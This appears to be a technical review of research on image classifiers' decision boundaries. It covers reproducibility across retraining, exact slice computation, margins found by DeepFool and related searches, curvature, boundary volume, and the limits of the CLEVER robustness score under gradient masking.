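The study used 500 planes with 2,500 points each and five training runs per architecture. It calls R an "intersection over union" score, but its formula divides by the number of grid points, so R is the share of points on which the networks agree. If the networks agree on 80% of the points, the true intersection over union is 67%.

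Six of the architectures were convolutional networks (VGG-19, ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and three widths of WideResNet), which apply the same small filters all over an image. The vision transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer divide the image into patches. The simplest architecture was a fully connected network with five hidden layers.

Slices from repeated training runs of the same architecture looked much alike, as did slices from different convolutional networks. On a plane through images of an aeroplane, a frog and a bird, ViT and MLP-Mixer consistently had an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked. The fully connected network had the most fragmented slices. Among convolutional networks, the wider ones generally agreed more from run to run, and the widest WideResNet had the highest agreement score of all.

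The supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* compares the score with agreement on the 10,000 test images and on 100,000 versions of test images altered in ways such as rotation, blurring and recolouring.

| Network | Agreement on test images | Agreement on altered images | Reproducibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-30 | 96.2% | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
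| ViT | 86.9% | 78.4% | 75.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.6% | 69.9% | 66.5% |

Two ResNet-18 networks that differ only in their random seeds disagree on 4% of the test images but on 16% of the points in the planes through three images. High accuracy forces much of the agreement on test images. Each network classifies 95.3% of them correctly, so both must be correct, and agree, on at least 90.6%. No such constraint applies to the points between images in the planes.

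The comparison across architectures is less clean because the networks differ in accuracy. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 and ViT make similar test predictions but have very different boundaries. However, the small ViT in their accuracy table, trained from scratch, classifies only 75.5% of test images correctly, so it must disagree with ResNet-18 on at least 19.8% of them. The repeated runs of a single architecture are better evidence that equally accurate networks can have different boundaries. Accuracy does not fully determine the reproducibility score, since MLP-Mixer, at 82.0%, is more accurate than ViT but less reproducible.

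The training method also affects how closely two networks' boundaries match. When Somepalli and colleagues added SAM, a technique that favours solutions whose error changes little when the weights change, ResNet-18's score rose from 83.7% to 87.2%, while its accuracy rose only from 95.3% to 95.7%. They also trained networks to imitate the outputs of another network. In almost every pairing, the imitator's slices matched that network's more closely than did the slices of an otherwise identical network trained in the ordinary way.

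### Fragments near the interpolation threshold

In a second experiment, Somepalli and colleagues varied the width of ResNet-18 by changing k, which sets the number of filters in each layer. The standard network has k = 64. They trained one set of networks on the correct labels and another with 20% of the training labels wrong. In the second set, test error fell until k = 4, rose to a peak at k = 10 and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The peak is near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network is just large enough to fit its training labels.

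With wrong labels in the training data, the slices changed in step with the error. In one example, the network with k = 4 fitted only one of the three images. At k = 10 it fitted all three, but the plane was split into many small regions. By k = 20 most of these regions had disappeared. Somepalli and colleagues measured this with a fragmentation score, the number of connected regions in a slice averaged over 1,000 planes. The score peaked sharply around k = 10 with wrong labels and more mildly around k = 7 with correct ones.

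The reproducibility score also dropped near the threshold, so retraining produced different fragments each time. Any particular fragment is therefore due to the random seed rather than to something in the photographs.

There are two possible reasons why wrong labels do so much damage at this width. The network may need a pocket of the wrong class around each mislabelled image, and test images may fall into these pockets. Or the boundary may oscillate more than fitting the labels requires. Somepalli and colleagues favour the second explanation. Wider networks also fit nearly all the wrong labels, but with far fewer fragments. The distance from mislabelled images to the boundary also grew with width beyond k = 10, even as test error fell.

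The fragment counts are better evidence than the distances, which Somepalli and colleagues measured in random directions. Such directions rarely lead to the nearest boundary or to other photographs, so a pocket could grow along them while shrinking in the directions where test images lie.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, found the same peak with a different convolutional network and 10% wrong labels. They also tested whether fragmentation could rank other trained networks by their generalization gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. On a public benchmark, the average rank correlation was 0.45 over four development tasks and 0.54 over four test tasks, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. On one task it was −0.23. The averages were higher, at 0.54 and 0.66, when they ranked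 networks by the share of each slice given a label that none of the three images had. Averages over many slices therefore give some information about how a network treats new photographs. They did not retest the reproducibility score.

### Computing a slice exactly

A grid can miss any region narrower than the gap between its points. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, avoid this by computing the regions and the boundary directly, up to the computer's rounding error. Their method works for piecewise-linear networks, such as those with ReLUs. Turning the two coordinates of a plane into an image is itself a linear step, so on the plane such a network is just a piecewise-linear network with two inputs. The algorithm has five steps:

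1. Choose a polygon in the plane, for example one around three images.
2. Each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line. Find where these lines cross one another and the edges of the polygon.
3. Treat the crossings as the nodes of a graph and the segments between them as its edges. A search for the shortest loops then finds the regions.
4. Inside each region, every first-layer neuron stays on or stays off, so each second-layer neuron also switches along a straight line there. Divide the region along these lines, and repeat for the remaining layers.
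5. In each final region, the difference between two logits is linear. The boundary is the line segment where the difference is zero, provided that no third class scores higher.

A set of n lines that all cross one another has n(n − 1)/2 crossings, so the work in each region grows roughly with the square of the number of lines. For an untrained layer of 1,000 neurons with 8,002 inputs, SplineCam found about 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. For VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, it found 1,000 regions in about seven minutes. Humayun and colleagues used a machine with eight graphics processors.

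Extending this to the whole input space is not realistic. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that even for networks with one hidden layer, no fast algorithm can count the regions exactly unless a widely believed conjecture is false. With two hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard.

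On a single slice, region counts can differ greatly between networks. With MNIST, Humayun and colleagues found 318 regions for a fully connected network and 8,814 for a convolutional one with slightly fewer parameters. The regions had four corners on average in both cases, but we can learn little about either network from that average. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves that in a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, and that the average approaches 2d as the network grows. On a plane, d is 2, so the average approaches four.

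SplineCam's slice is exact only for the network it analyses. In their VGG experiments, Humayun and colleagues replaced max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, with simpler operations. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) lists SplineCam's lack of support for max-pooling as a notable limitation, because many convolutional networks use it.

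### From the slice to the whole space

Even when the boundary within a slice is computed exactly, the slice contains none of the input space's volume, because a plane has only two of the 3,072 dimensions. Humayun and colleagues followed a network as it learned to tell tabby cats from Egyptian cats. Between epochs 100 and 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the boundary moved out of one of their slices, leaving it with a single label. A network that can still tell the two breeds apart must have a boundary elsewhere.

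If both axes of a flat slice use the same unit, distances on it are true distances in input space, unlike those on a decision map. But the distance from an image to the nearest boundary on the slice is only an upper limit on its input margin, because a closer boundary may lie outside the slice. To show the margin, a slice has to include the direction from the image to the nearest boundary in input space.

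Humayun and colleagues suggest that a single slice may be enough to characterise the regions around an image. They drew 20 slices at random angles around each of five images and found that the average region size varied much less between slices than individual region sizes did within a slice. But averages over many regions tend to vary less than single regions do, so this comparison is weak evidence. It also concerns the size of the linear regions, not the position of the decision boundary.

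Most of each plot shows inputs that give at least one of the three images a negative weight, although Somepalli and colleagues write that their planes focus on the blends between images. The blends lie inside the triangle formed by the three images. A triangle fills at most half of a rectangle drawn around it, and at most about 35% when the rectangle extends 10% further on every side, as it does in their plots. Even the blends are superimposed images, which a classifier will seldom be given and which have no correct label.

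The agreement on altered photographs partly answers this objection. Those images are closer to natural inputs, and the four architectures rank in the same order on them as on the planes, with similar percentages. But the order is also the same on plain test images, and the comparison covers only four architectures. It makes the score more credible as a summary of how much retrained networks differ, but it doesn't show that any particular border on a slice matters for real photographs.

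SplineCam can also produce inputs that lie exactly on the boundary. For a network trained on MNIST, some inputs on the boundary between 2 and 3 clearly looked like a 3, which suggests that the boundary was badly placed there. Anyone can check such an example directly, as with the odd pockets on decision maps.

### Equally accurate models with different boundaries

The Rashomon effect is the existence of many equally good models for the same data. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, studied it without drawing planes. For each training setup, they trained 100 copies of a network, changing only sources of randomness such as the initial weights. Their CIFAR-10 networks averaged about 86% accuracy, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point or less. Yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two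 of the networks with similar accuracy gave different labels.

That figure depends on how many networks are compared, because an image counts if even one network disagrees with the others. Two networks that are each 86% accurate can disagree on at most 28% of the images, since they agree whenever both are right. Even so, the result extends the finding about slices to ordinary photographs, because the labels the networks give them depend partly on the random seed.

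Apicella and colleagues also compared networks that gave an image the same label, using methods that score how much each input feature contributed to the decision. The highest-scoring features often differed, so the networks may have reached the same answer from different evidence. *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a 2025 review of such differences between models, reports that these conflicts are common.

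An explanation based on a decision boundary therefore explains one trained model. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant who falls just outside its boundary, but an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. The first model's boundary correctly explains the bank's decision, but it is not evidence that the applicant is a bad risk. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a similar example and notes that predictions vary most between models near decision boundaries, which is where people most often want such explanations.

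Retraining can show which features of a boundary depend on the random seed, but a feature that persists across seeds doesn't necessarily reflect the task. The "automobile" region appeared in run after run of ViT and MLP-Mixer but in none of the convolutional networks, so it came at least partly from the architecture. To argue that a border reflects the task, a researcher would need to find it in accurate models of several different kinds, preferably trained on different data.

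Claims about robustness also apply only to a particular trained model, because retraining changes the boundary and therefore the input margins. The change may be modest. With five seeds on MNIST, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) found that distances to the boundary varied less across seeds for one image than across images for one seed. But a margin measured before retraining is only an estimate of the new network's margin, and a radius certified for the old network is not guaranteed for the new one.

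## Distance and curvature of the boundary around test images

To measure an image's input margin, researchers have to find the nearest decision boundary, which could lie in any direction in input space. Most searches start from the gradient of the logits at the image, which gives a direction and a first estimate of the distance.

### The first-order estimate

Let F_k(x) = z_y(x) − z_k(x) be the lead of the predicted class y over a rival k. The gradient ∇F_k lists how fast the lead changes with each pixel. If the lead kept falling at the rate it has at x, it would reach zero after a distance of

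F_k(x) / ‖∇F_k(x)‖

The smallest of these values over all rivals is the first-order estimate of the input margin. If the class with the second-highest logit gives the smallest value, the estimate is the logit margin divided by the norm of the gradient of the logit difference. For a linear classifier, the gradient is w and the estimate is exact. Multiplying every logit by 5 also multiplies the gradient by 5, so the estimate, unlike the logit margin, does not change.

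For a curved score, the estimate can be too small or too large. Suppose a classifier has one input feature and a lead of x² − 1, and the input is at x = 3. The nearest boundary point is x = 1, so the true distance is 2. The lead is 8 and the slope is 6, which gives an estimate of 1.33. If the lead is instead tanh(x), which levels off as x grows, and the input is at x = 1, the boundary is at x = 0 and the true distance is 1. The lead is 0.76 and the slope is 0.42, which gives an estimate of 1.81.

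### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned this estimate into a search:

1. At the current point, compute the estimated distance to the boundary with each rival.
2. Move to the nearest of these estimated boundaries, by adding −F_k ∇F_k / ‖∇F_k‖² to the input.
3. If the label has not changed, repeat from the new point.
4. Lengthen the total change by 2%, so that it ends beyond the boundary and not exactly on it.

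In the first example, DeepFool takes steps of 1.33, 0.53 and 0.13, which add up to 1.99, close to the true distance of 2. In the second, the first step of 1.81 crosses the boundary and the search stops, although a step of just over 1 would have been enough. The result is still a valid upper limit on the input margin, but it is loose. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and may miss the shortest change. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) makes the same point but calls DeepFool very effective in practice.

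On networks trained on ImageNet, DeepFool's average change, measured as the length of the change divided by the length of the image, was 0.0019 for GoogLeNet and 0.0027 for CaffeNet. The fast gradient sign method gave 0.047 and 0.035. The two methods therefore rank the two networks' robustness in opposite orders. DeepFool's ranking is more credible because its upper limits on the distance to the boundary are much tighter, but neither ranking is proven.

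The gap between the methods partly reflects the choice of norm. The fast gradient sign method suits the max norm, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured perturbations in the Euclidean norm. The slower search by Szegedy's group is a fairer comparison, and DeepFool's gain over it was mostly in speed. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average perturbation was 0.023 for DeepFool and 0.024 for the older search, but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and the older search took more than 50.

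### Searching in fifty perpendicular directions

A single distance does not show whether the boundary is close in one direction or in many, so in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues looked for several short changes to each image, all at right angles to one another. If the boundary were a single flat plane, the shortest change that reached it would be perpendicular to it, and no change at right angles to that one would reach it. So when a second change at right angles to the first also reaches a boundary nearby, either the boundary bends or another piece of it is close.

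Their procedure has four steps:

1. Find a short change that makes the network misclassify the image and keeps every pixel value valid. The search minimises the length of the change, multiplied by a penalty, plus the inverse of the classification error measure used in training.
2. Search again, with the extra condition that the new change is perpendicular to all the earlier ones.
3. Stop after 50 changes, a limit that computing time imposes.
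4. Draw 100 random directions that mix the ones already found, and locate the boundary along each by repeatedly halving an interval. Repeat this for subspaces made from the first two directions, the first three and so on.

Two earlier studies chose perpendicular directions and then clipped out-of-range pixel values, which changes the angles between the directions. Paiton and colleagues checked this on 100 MNIST images and found no pair of clipped directions that was exactly perpendicular. Their own search avoids the problem by including the pixel limits as a constraint.

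The experiments used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that all the networks in a comparison classified correctly. The networks were a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet-70, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The adversarial training used perturbations of size 0.5.

### Distances before and after adversarial training

The supplementary results include the accuracy of an ordinary and an adversarially trained network after changes of several lengths to the images. Dividing these accuracies by the accuracy on unchanged images gives the share of the 100 images that each network misclassifies within a given distance.

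| Distance from the image | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

For the ordinary network, the boundary is within 0.25 of almost every image, even in the tenth direction. Adversarial training raises the median distance in the first direction from between 0.1 and 0.25 to between 0.5 and 1. For 28 of the 100 images, however, the boundary is still within 0.5, the perturbation size used in training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy on unchanged images is 90.8%, compared with 95.3% for the ordinary network.

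The distance to the boundary grew most over the first few directions the search added, then slowly. Along the random mixtures, the boundary was usually at a similar distance, though occasionally much further away. If the boundary inside a 50-dimensional subspace were a single flat plane, a random line through the image would typically meet it at about ten times the shortest distance. Paiton and colleagues describe the boundary in these subspaces as only marginally further away than at its closest point. The table supports this description better for the ordinary network than for the adversarially trained one, where the median in the tenth direction is above 1.

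The random directions probably make the boundary look a little closer than it is, because Paiton and colleagues left out directions in which the boundary lies outside the valid pixel range. In some subspaces this removed up to 60% of the directions for the ordinary network and 40% for the adversarially trained one. A larger change to an image is more likely to push some pixel out of range, so the omitted distances were probably longer on average.

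The training method affected distance to the boundary more than the architecture did. The two ordinary networks had similar distances. The adversarially trained WideResNet had somewhat larger distances than the adversarially trained ResNet, but this difference was much smaller than the one made by adversarial training itself.

All of these distances are upper bounds, like DeepFool's. A search that works badly on one network would overestimate that network's distances, and misleading gradients have caused such failures in other distance estimates. Paiton and colleagues do not prove that their search avoids this problem. However, the gap between the two training methods is large, and the adversarially trained network's boundary was flatter, which should make a search easier.

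### Measuring how much the boundary curves

An arrow pointing straight out of a flat boundary keeps its direction as it moves along the boundary. On a sphere of radius r, it turns by 1/r radians per unit of distance. The shape operator takes a direction of travel along the boundary and returns how the arrow turns. The principal curvatures are the rates at which the arrow tilts in directions where it tilts only forwards or backwards, never sideways. A cylinder of radius r has one principal curvature of 1/r around it and another of 0 along it.

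The boundary in a 3,072-dimensional space has 3,071 dimensions of its own, and therefore 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. If v is a direction of length 1 along the boundary, then apart from the sign,

curvature along v = (second derivative of F along v) / ‖∇F‖

where F is the difference between the two tied logits. The sphere gives a quick check. It is the set where F = ‖x‖² − r² is zero, its second derivative is 2 in every direction, and its gradient has length 2r, so the formula gives 1/r.

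Second derivatives cannot measure the curvature of a ReLU network's boundary. The boundary is made of flat pieces, where the second derivative is zero, and bends only at the creases between them, where the second derivative does not exist. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained networks with a smooth alternative to the ReLU, which hardly changed their accuracy. The curvature results apply to these smooth networks and carry over to ReLU networks only if the creases together form a similar overall shape.

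They measured curvature around 50 of the test images, using the first ten directions for each. The boundary curved more close to an image, where the short changes cross it, than between two different test images. Adversarial training made both parts flatter. Curvature was much greater within the subspaces of short changes than within random subspaces. A study that sampled only random directions would therefore have found a flatter boundary and a smaller effect of adversarial training.

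The sign of the curvature is harder to interpret because Paiton and colleagues seem to use opposite sign conventions in two statements. They define negative curvature as the boundary bowing away from the image, and report that ordinary networks tend to have it. But they also write that the nearest boundary point can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature exceeds the distance to the image. That restriction applies to a boundary that wraps around the image, not one that bulges towards it.

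They also argue that earlier formulas for curvature are incorrect, and tested those formulas on spheres, where the correct curvatures are known. A formula from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli had an average error of 150,000 in one case where every curvature should have been 0.1. The case against a 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues is weaker. Its average error was always 1/r divided by the number of dimensions, where r is the sphere's radius. One extra zero among otherwise correct curvatures would produce the same error, which would be negligible for an image with thousands of pixel values.

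The first-order estimate is accurate only if the lead falls at a steady rate on the way to the boundary, so a flatter boundary is not enough by itself. In the tanh example, the boundary is a single point and has no curvature, but the estimate is still 81% too large.

### Which classes lie nearby

Each of the 50 short changes moves the image into another class. Paiton and colleagues measured the variety of these classes by their entropy, −Σ p_k ln p_k, where p_k is the share of the changes that lead to class k. The entropy is 0 if every change leads to the same class and about 2.2 if all nine other classes are equally common. The second figure assumes natural logarithms, which the size of the reported values suggests but does not prove.

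| Class of the image | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | WideResNet-70, ordinary | WideResNet-70, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Car | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Dog | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
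| Horse | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Truck | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.79 |

Adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes in the ResNet but only six in the WideResNet. The average rose by 0.18 in the ResNet and 0.07 in the WideResNet. The values for individual classes are unstable. For cats, entropy rose sharply in one network and fell in the other. Each value comes from about ten images, and Paiton and colleagues trained only one copy of each CIFAR-10 network.

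They conclude that after adversarial training, the classes near an image are less informative about which classes resemble it. The ResNet results give this some support, but the WideResNet results give very little. Entropy also measures only how evenly the neighbours are spread across classes, not how similar they are to the image. A cat image would have an entropy of 0 whether only trucks or only dogs were nearby.

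### Which explanations of adversarial perturbations survive

Paiton and colleagues consider two earlier explanations of adversarial examples refuted. Szegedy's group had suggested that adversarial examples are isolated points, so rare that a test set almost never contains one. Yu and colleagues suggested in 2019 that they come from sharp protrusions of the boundary towards the image. Neither explanation fits a boundary that is close to the image in 50 perpendicular directions and in most of the random directions between them. The results favour the view, held by Goodfellow's group among others, that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions.

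The evidence against isolated points is strong for the CIFAR-10 images. It shows less about how far the regions beyond the boundary extend, because the search stops where the label changes and does not measure how soon the label changes back. The evidence is weaker for MNIST. The search found fewer than 30 perpendicular directions for more than 95% of 500 MNIST test images. With only six directions, 90% of the random mixtures for the ordinary network met the boundary outside the valid pixel range. Paiton and colleagues call the MNIST results largely consistent with the others, but the claim about large subspaces depends mainly on CIFAR-10.

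A boundary that is close in 50 directions is also compatible with the finding that random noise seldom changes a label. On average, about 13% of the length of a random change to 3,072 pixel values lies in any given 50-dimensional subspace, so noise of length 0.5 moves the image by only about 0.06 within the subspace where the boundary is close.

### Margins by image frequency

The perpendicular directions differ from image to image, so they are hard to relate to anything in the data. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) used the same directions for every image. They took these from the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, ranging from gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) to alternation between neighbouring pixels (high frequencies). They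 restricted DeepFool to one small group of frequencies at a time and recorded the length of the change needed to cross the boundary.

For MNIST and ImageNet, the margin was small at low frequencies and large at high ones. For CIFAR-10 it was more even. A further experiment tested whether the pattern came from the data or the network's design by training new networks on images with their high and low frequencies swapped. For MNIST and ImageNet, the pattern mostly reversed. The reversal wasn't exact, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.2% to 68.1%, so the architecture also has some influence.

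They then removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on the filtered images had very large margins at high frequencies and still classified 89.7% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 93.0% for the original network. But the original network classified only 27.5% of the filtered images correctly. It had relied on fine detail that people barely notice, and its boundary was close to the images in those directions. Because this experiment changed the data but not the architecture, it is good evidence that the information in the training images determines where the margin is small.

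Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues go further and claim that networks create boundaries only where they find features that distinguish the classes. Results on an artificial dataset with 100 features, only one of them informative, partly support this. The median margin was 2.5 along the informative feature and 12.4 when DeepFool could use all the other features together, so the network was much less sensitive to the others but did not ignore them. The median was 27.9 in a random three-dimensional subspace and 102 in one perpendicular to the informative feature. A random subspace overlaps slightly with the informative direction, which makes the difference in margins look much smaller.

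A second artificial dataset shows that training does not necessarily produce the boundary with the largest input margin. One feature separated the classes by a small distance ε on each side of zero. Along another, the classes alternated in stripes 10 units apart, so a boundary halfway between stripes would be 5 units from the data. Networks used the stripes when ε was below 0.2 but switched abruptly to the first feature once ε exceeded 0.5, although a boundary at zero was roughly ten times closer to the data. All the networks classified every test point correctly, so accuracy did not reveal the switch.

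This sensitivity to the data may help explain the effect of adversarial training, which changes the training images only slightly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that it increased margins at all frequencies, and most at high frequencies, even though the perturbations for CIFAR-10 were concentrated at low frequencies. The researchers suggest that the perturbations hide some features from the network, which then stops relying on them.

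They also tested how few altered images are enough to move the boundary. They took a trained CIFAR-10 network, replaced 100 training images with versions altered by DeepFool, kept the correct labels and trained a little longer. Accuracy stayed at 90%. The boundary moved much further from those 100 images in the direction of the original perturbation, but changed far less near 1,000 unaltered images. The effect is therefore mostly local, and a large margin around the altered images is weak evidence of a large margin around others.

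### The size of the boundary near the data

Distances and curvatures describe the boundary one point at a time. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimated the boundary's size within a whole region. A boundary that folds back and forth is larger than a smooth one, and they expected networks with smaller boundaries to be more accurate on new data. Mathematicians call this size a volume because the boundary has n − 1 dimensions in an n-dimensional input space.

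No one can measure this surface directly in thousands of dimensions, but a thin layer around it is easier to handle. By a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939, the layer of all points within a small distance ε of a smooth surface has a volume of about

2ε × the volume of the surface

The correction terms depend on curvature and shrink quickly as ε does. Burfitt and colleagues drew 100,000 random points from a region and used the fast gradient sign method to test whether the label changed within ε of each point. The share of points where it did is proportional to the volume of the layer. The test underestimates this share because the attack sometimes misses a label change.

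The attack measures distance in the max norm, whereas Weyl's formula uses ordinary distance. Burfitt and colleagues argue that this does not affect comparisons between networks, because the ratio of ordinary to max-norm distance is almost constant for a randomly oriented flat boundary in many dimensions. They give the limit of this ratio as about 0.8, which cannot be right, since the ordinary length of a change is never less than its largest single-pixel change. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. Their argument still works, because the ratio is nearly constant for any given input size, but they assume random orientation, and real gradients may be concentrated on a few pixels.

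They measured two regions, one around the training images and one around the points where straight lines between images of different classes cross the decision boundary. They trained ten networks at each setting of dropout, which switches off a random share of a layer's units at each training step.

With convolutional networks, the volume of the boundary around the training images was smallest at or slightly below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. On MNIST, with the Adam training method, the volume was smallest at a rate of 0.3 and accuracy was best at 0.4. The two rates were similarly close on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The volume of the boundary between the classes, however, generally rose with the dropout rate.

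The link was less stable for fully connected networks. On MNIST, the best accuracy again came near the smallest volume around the training images, but the volume between classes fell with dropout under one training method and rose under another. On Fashion-MNIST, the volume around the training images fell steadily, and the best accuracy came where the volume between classes was largest. On CIFAR-10, accuracy had three small peaks near three low points in the volume between classes.

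Burfitt and colleagues summarise these results as showing that the best accuracy occurs near a turning point of one of the two volumes. That rule is easy to satisfy, because both curves are noisy and both high and low points count. Most of the networks with more dropout also trained for longer, so the dropout rate was not the only thing that changed. The results also don't fully support their claim that volume is inversely proportional to accuracy in convolutional networks, since they show only that volume has low points roughly where accuracy is highest.

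Even where a small boundary volume is linked to accuracy on new images, it does not imply resistance to perturbations, because the boundary can still pass very close to every training image.

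## The CLEVER score and certified distances

DeepFool and similar searches give an upper bound on the input margin. If a search finds no other label within 0.3 of an image, the boundary may still be that close in a direction the search missed. Proving that no change of length 0.3 can alter the label requires a lower bound, a distance within which the label provably stays the same.

Testing random changes does not give a lower limit either. *It Begins with a Boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2026) shows a classifier for two data points, one red and one blue. The blue point lies in a thin spike of the red region, so the classifier mislabels it, but almost every small random change moves it out of the spike and produces the correct label. This classifier would score perfectly under a training method that requires only that most random changes produce correct labels.

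Exact verification does give lower limits, but only for networks of limited size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter wrote in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. A Lipschitz constant for the whole input space also gives a lower limit, but it is often tiny.

### How CLEVER works

CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates a lower limit for large networks without running an attack. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the Lipschitz constant for all inputs with a local one, L, which has to hold only within a distance R of the image x. If F_k(x) is the lead of the predicted class over a rival k, no change shorter than

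min(F_k(x) / L, R)

can put k ahead. For a smooth function, L is the largest gradient norm anywhere within R of the image. Nobody can check every point in that ball, so CLEVER estimates the maximum from samples:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball and compute the gradient norm of F_k at each.
2. Keep only the largest value.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper end-point, a, as the estimate of L.
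5. Divide the lead by a, and reduce the result to R if it is larger.

For a score that covers all rival classes, CLEVER repeats the procedure for each of them and takes the smallest result.

The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the maxima of ever larger batches settle into a stable pattern after rescaling, that pattern can take only three forms. The reverse Weibull is the one with a finite upper end-point:

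P(maximum ≤ y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a

where b and c set its scale and shape. The end-point can be higher than all 500 observed maxima, so CLEVER allows for somewhat steeper places than the ones it sampled.

Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a standard statistical test, and for nearly all of the images it did not reject the reverse Weibull distribution. But the test uses only the sampled gradients, so it cannot detect a steep place that no sample reached. In high dimensions, almost all uniformly drawn samples also come from near the surface of the ball. All the experiments used a radius of R = 5, and in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, more than half of such a ball's volume lies over 4.998 from its centre. Attacks on the four CIFAR-10 networks changed labels much closer to the image, at average distances of only 0.16 to 0.29.

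### CLEVER scores compared with attacks

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to an input that produces a chosen label. They used 11 networks and three kinds of target class. The table gives average Euclidean distances for the runner-up target, the most probable class other than the true one.

| Network | Distance found by the attack | CLEVER score |
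|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.504 | 0.987 |
| MNIST, convolutional with bounded ReLU | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.188 | 0.123 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.287 | 0.234 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.190 | 0.144 |

A lower limit cannot exceed a distance at which an attack changed the label. In three of these rows, the average score is larger than the attack distance, so the score must have been too large for at least some images. This happened in five of the 33 combinations of network and target.

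Weng and colleagues also compared the score with the attack's distance image by image on ImageNet. The score was larger for 15% to 25% of the images on Inception-v3, depending on the target, and for at most 4% on ResNet-50 and MobileNet. The actual error rates could be higher, because a score below the attack's distance can still exceed the true distance.

Weng and colleagues regard the scores as accurate for most images and note that the excesses on Inception-v3 were fairly small. CLEVER also did much better than an older method based on slopes between pairs of sampled points. For the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the older method gave 2.195, more than ten times the distance the attack needed. CLEVER can therefore be useful for roughly comparing networks, but a score of 0.2 for one image does not guarantee that every perturbation smaller than 0.2 will leave its label unchanged.

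### Gradient masking

Goodfellow (2018) wrote in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are too small, noisy or misleading to help an attack, although adversarial perturbations still exist. Goodfellow argued that gradient masking inflates CLEVER scores in the same way that it inflates the distances found by attacks.

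For example, suppose a classifier uses one feature x, the predicted class leads by F(x) = 1 − 4x, and the input is at x = 0. The boundary is at x = 0.25. The slope has magnitude 4 everywhere, so dividing the lead at the input, 1, by 4 gives the correct distance, 0.25.

Replacing x with a staircase h(x) that rises in steps of 0.01 changes the lead to 1 − 4h(x). Each step is flat for the first 99.9% of its width and climbs to the next level over the last 0.1%. The lead still reaches zero at x = 0.25, so the input is as easy to disturb as before. But the lead's slope has magnitude 0 on the flat parts and 4,000 on the climbs. If we sample the slope at 100 random points, there is a 90% chance that they all lie on flat parts. The estimated Lipschitz constant is then zero, the lead divided by it is infinite, and the score becomes R, however large R is.

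If one sample does land on a climb, the estimate becomes 1/4,000 = 0.00025. That is a valid lower limit, but only a thousandth of the true distance. More samples do not solve the problem, because the climbs can be narrower. If they take up a billionth of each step, the chance that all 512,000 of CLEVER's samples miss them is more than 99.9%.

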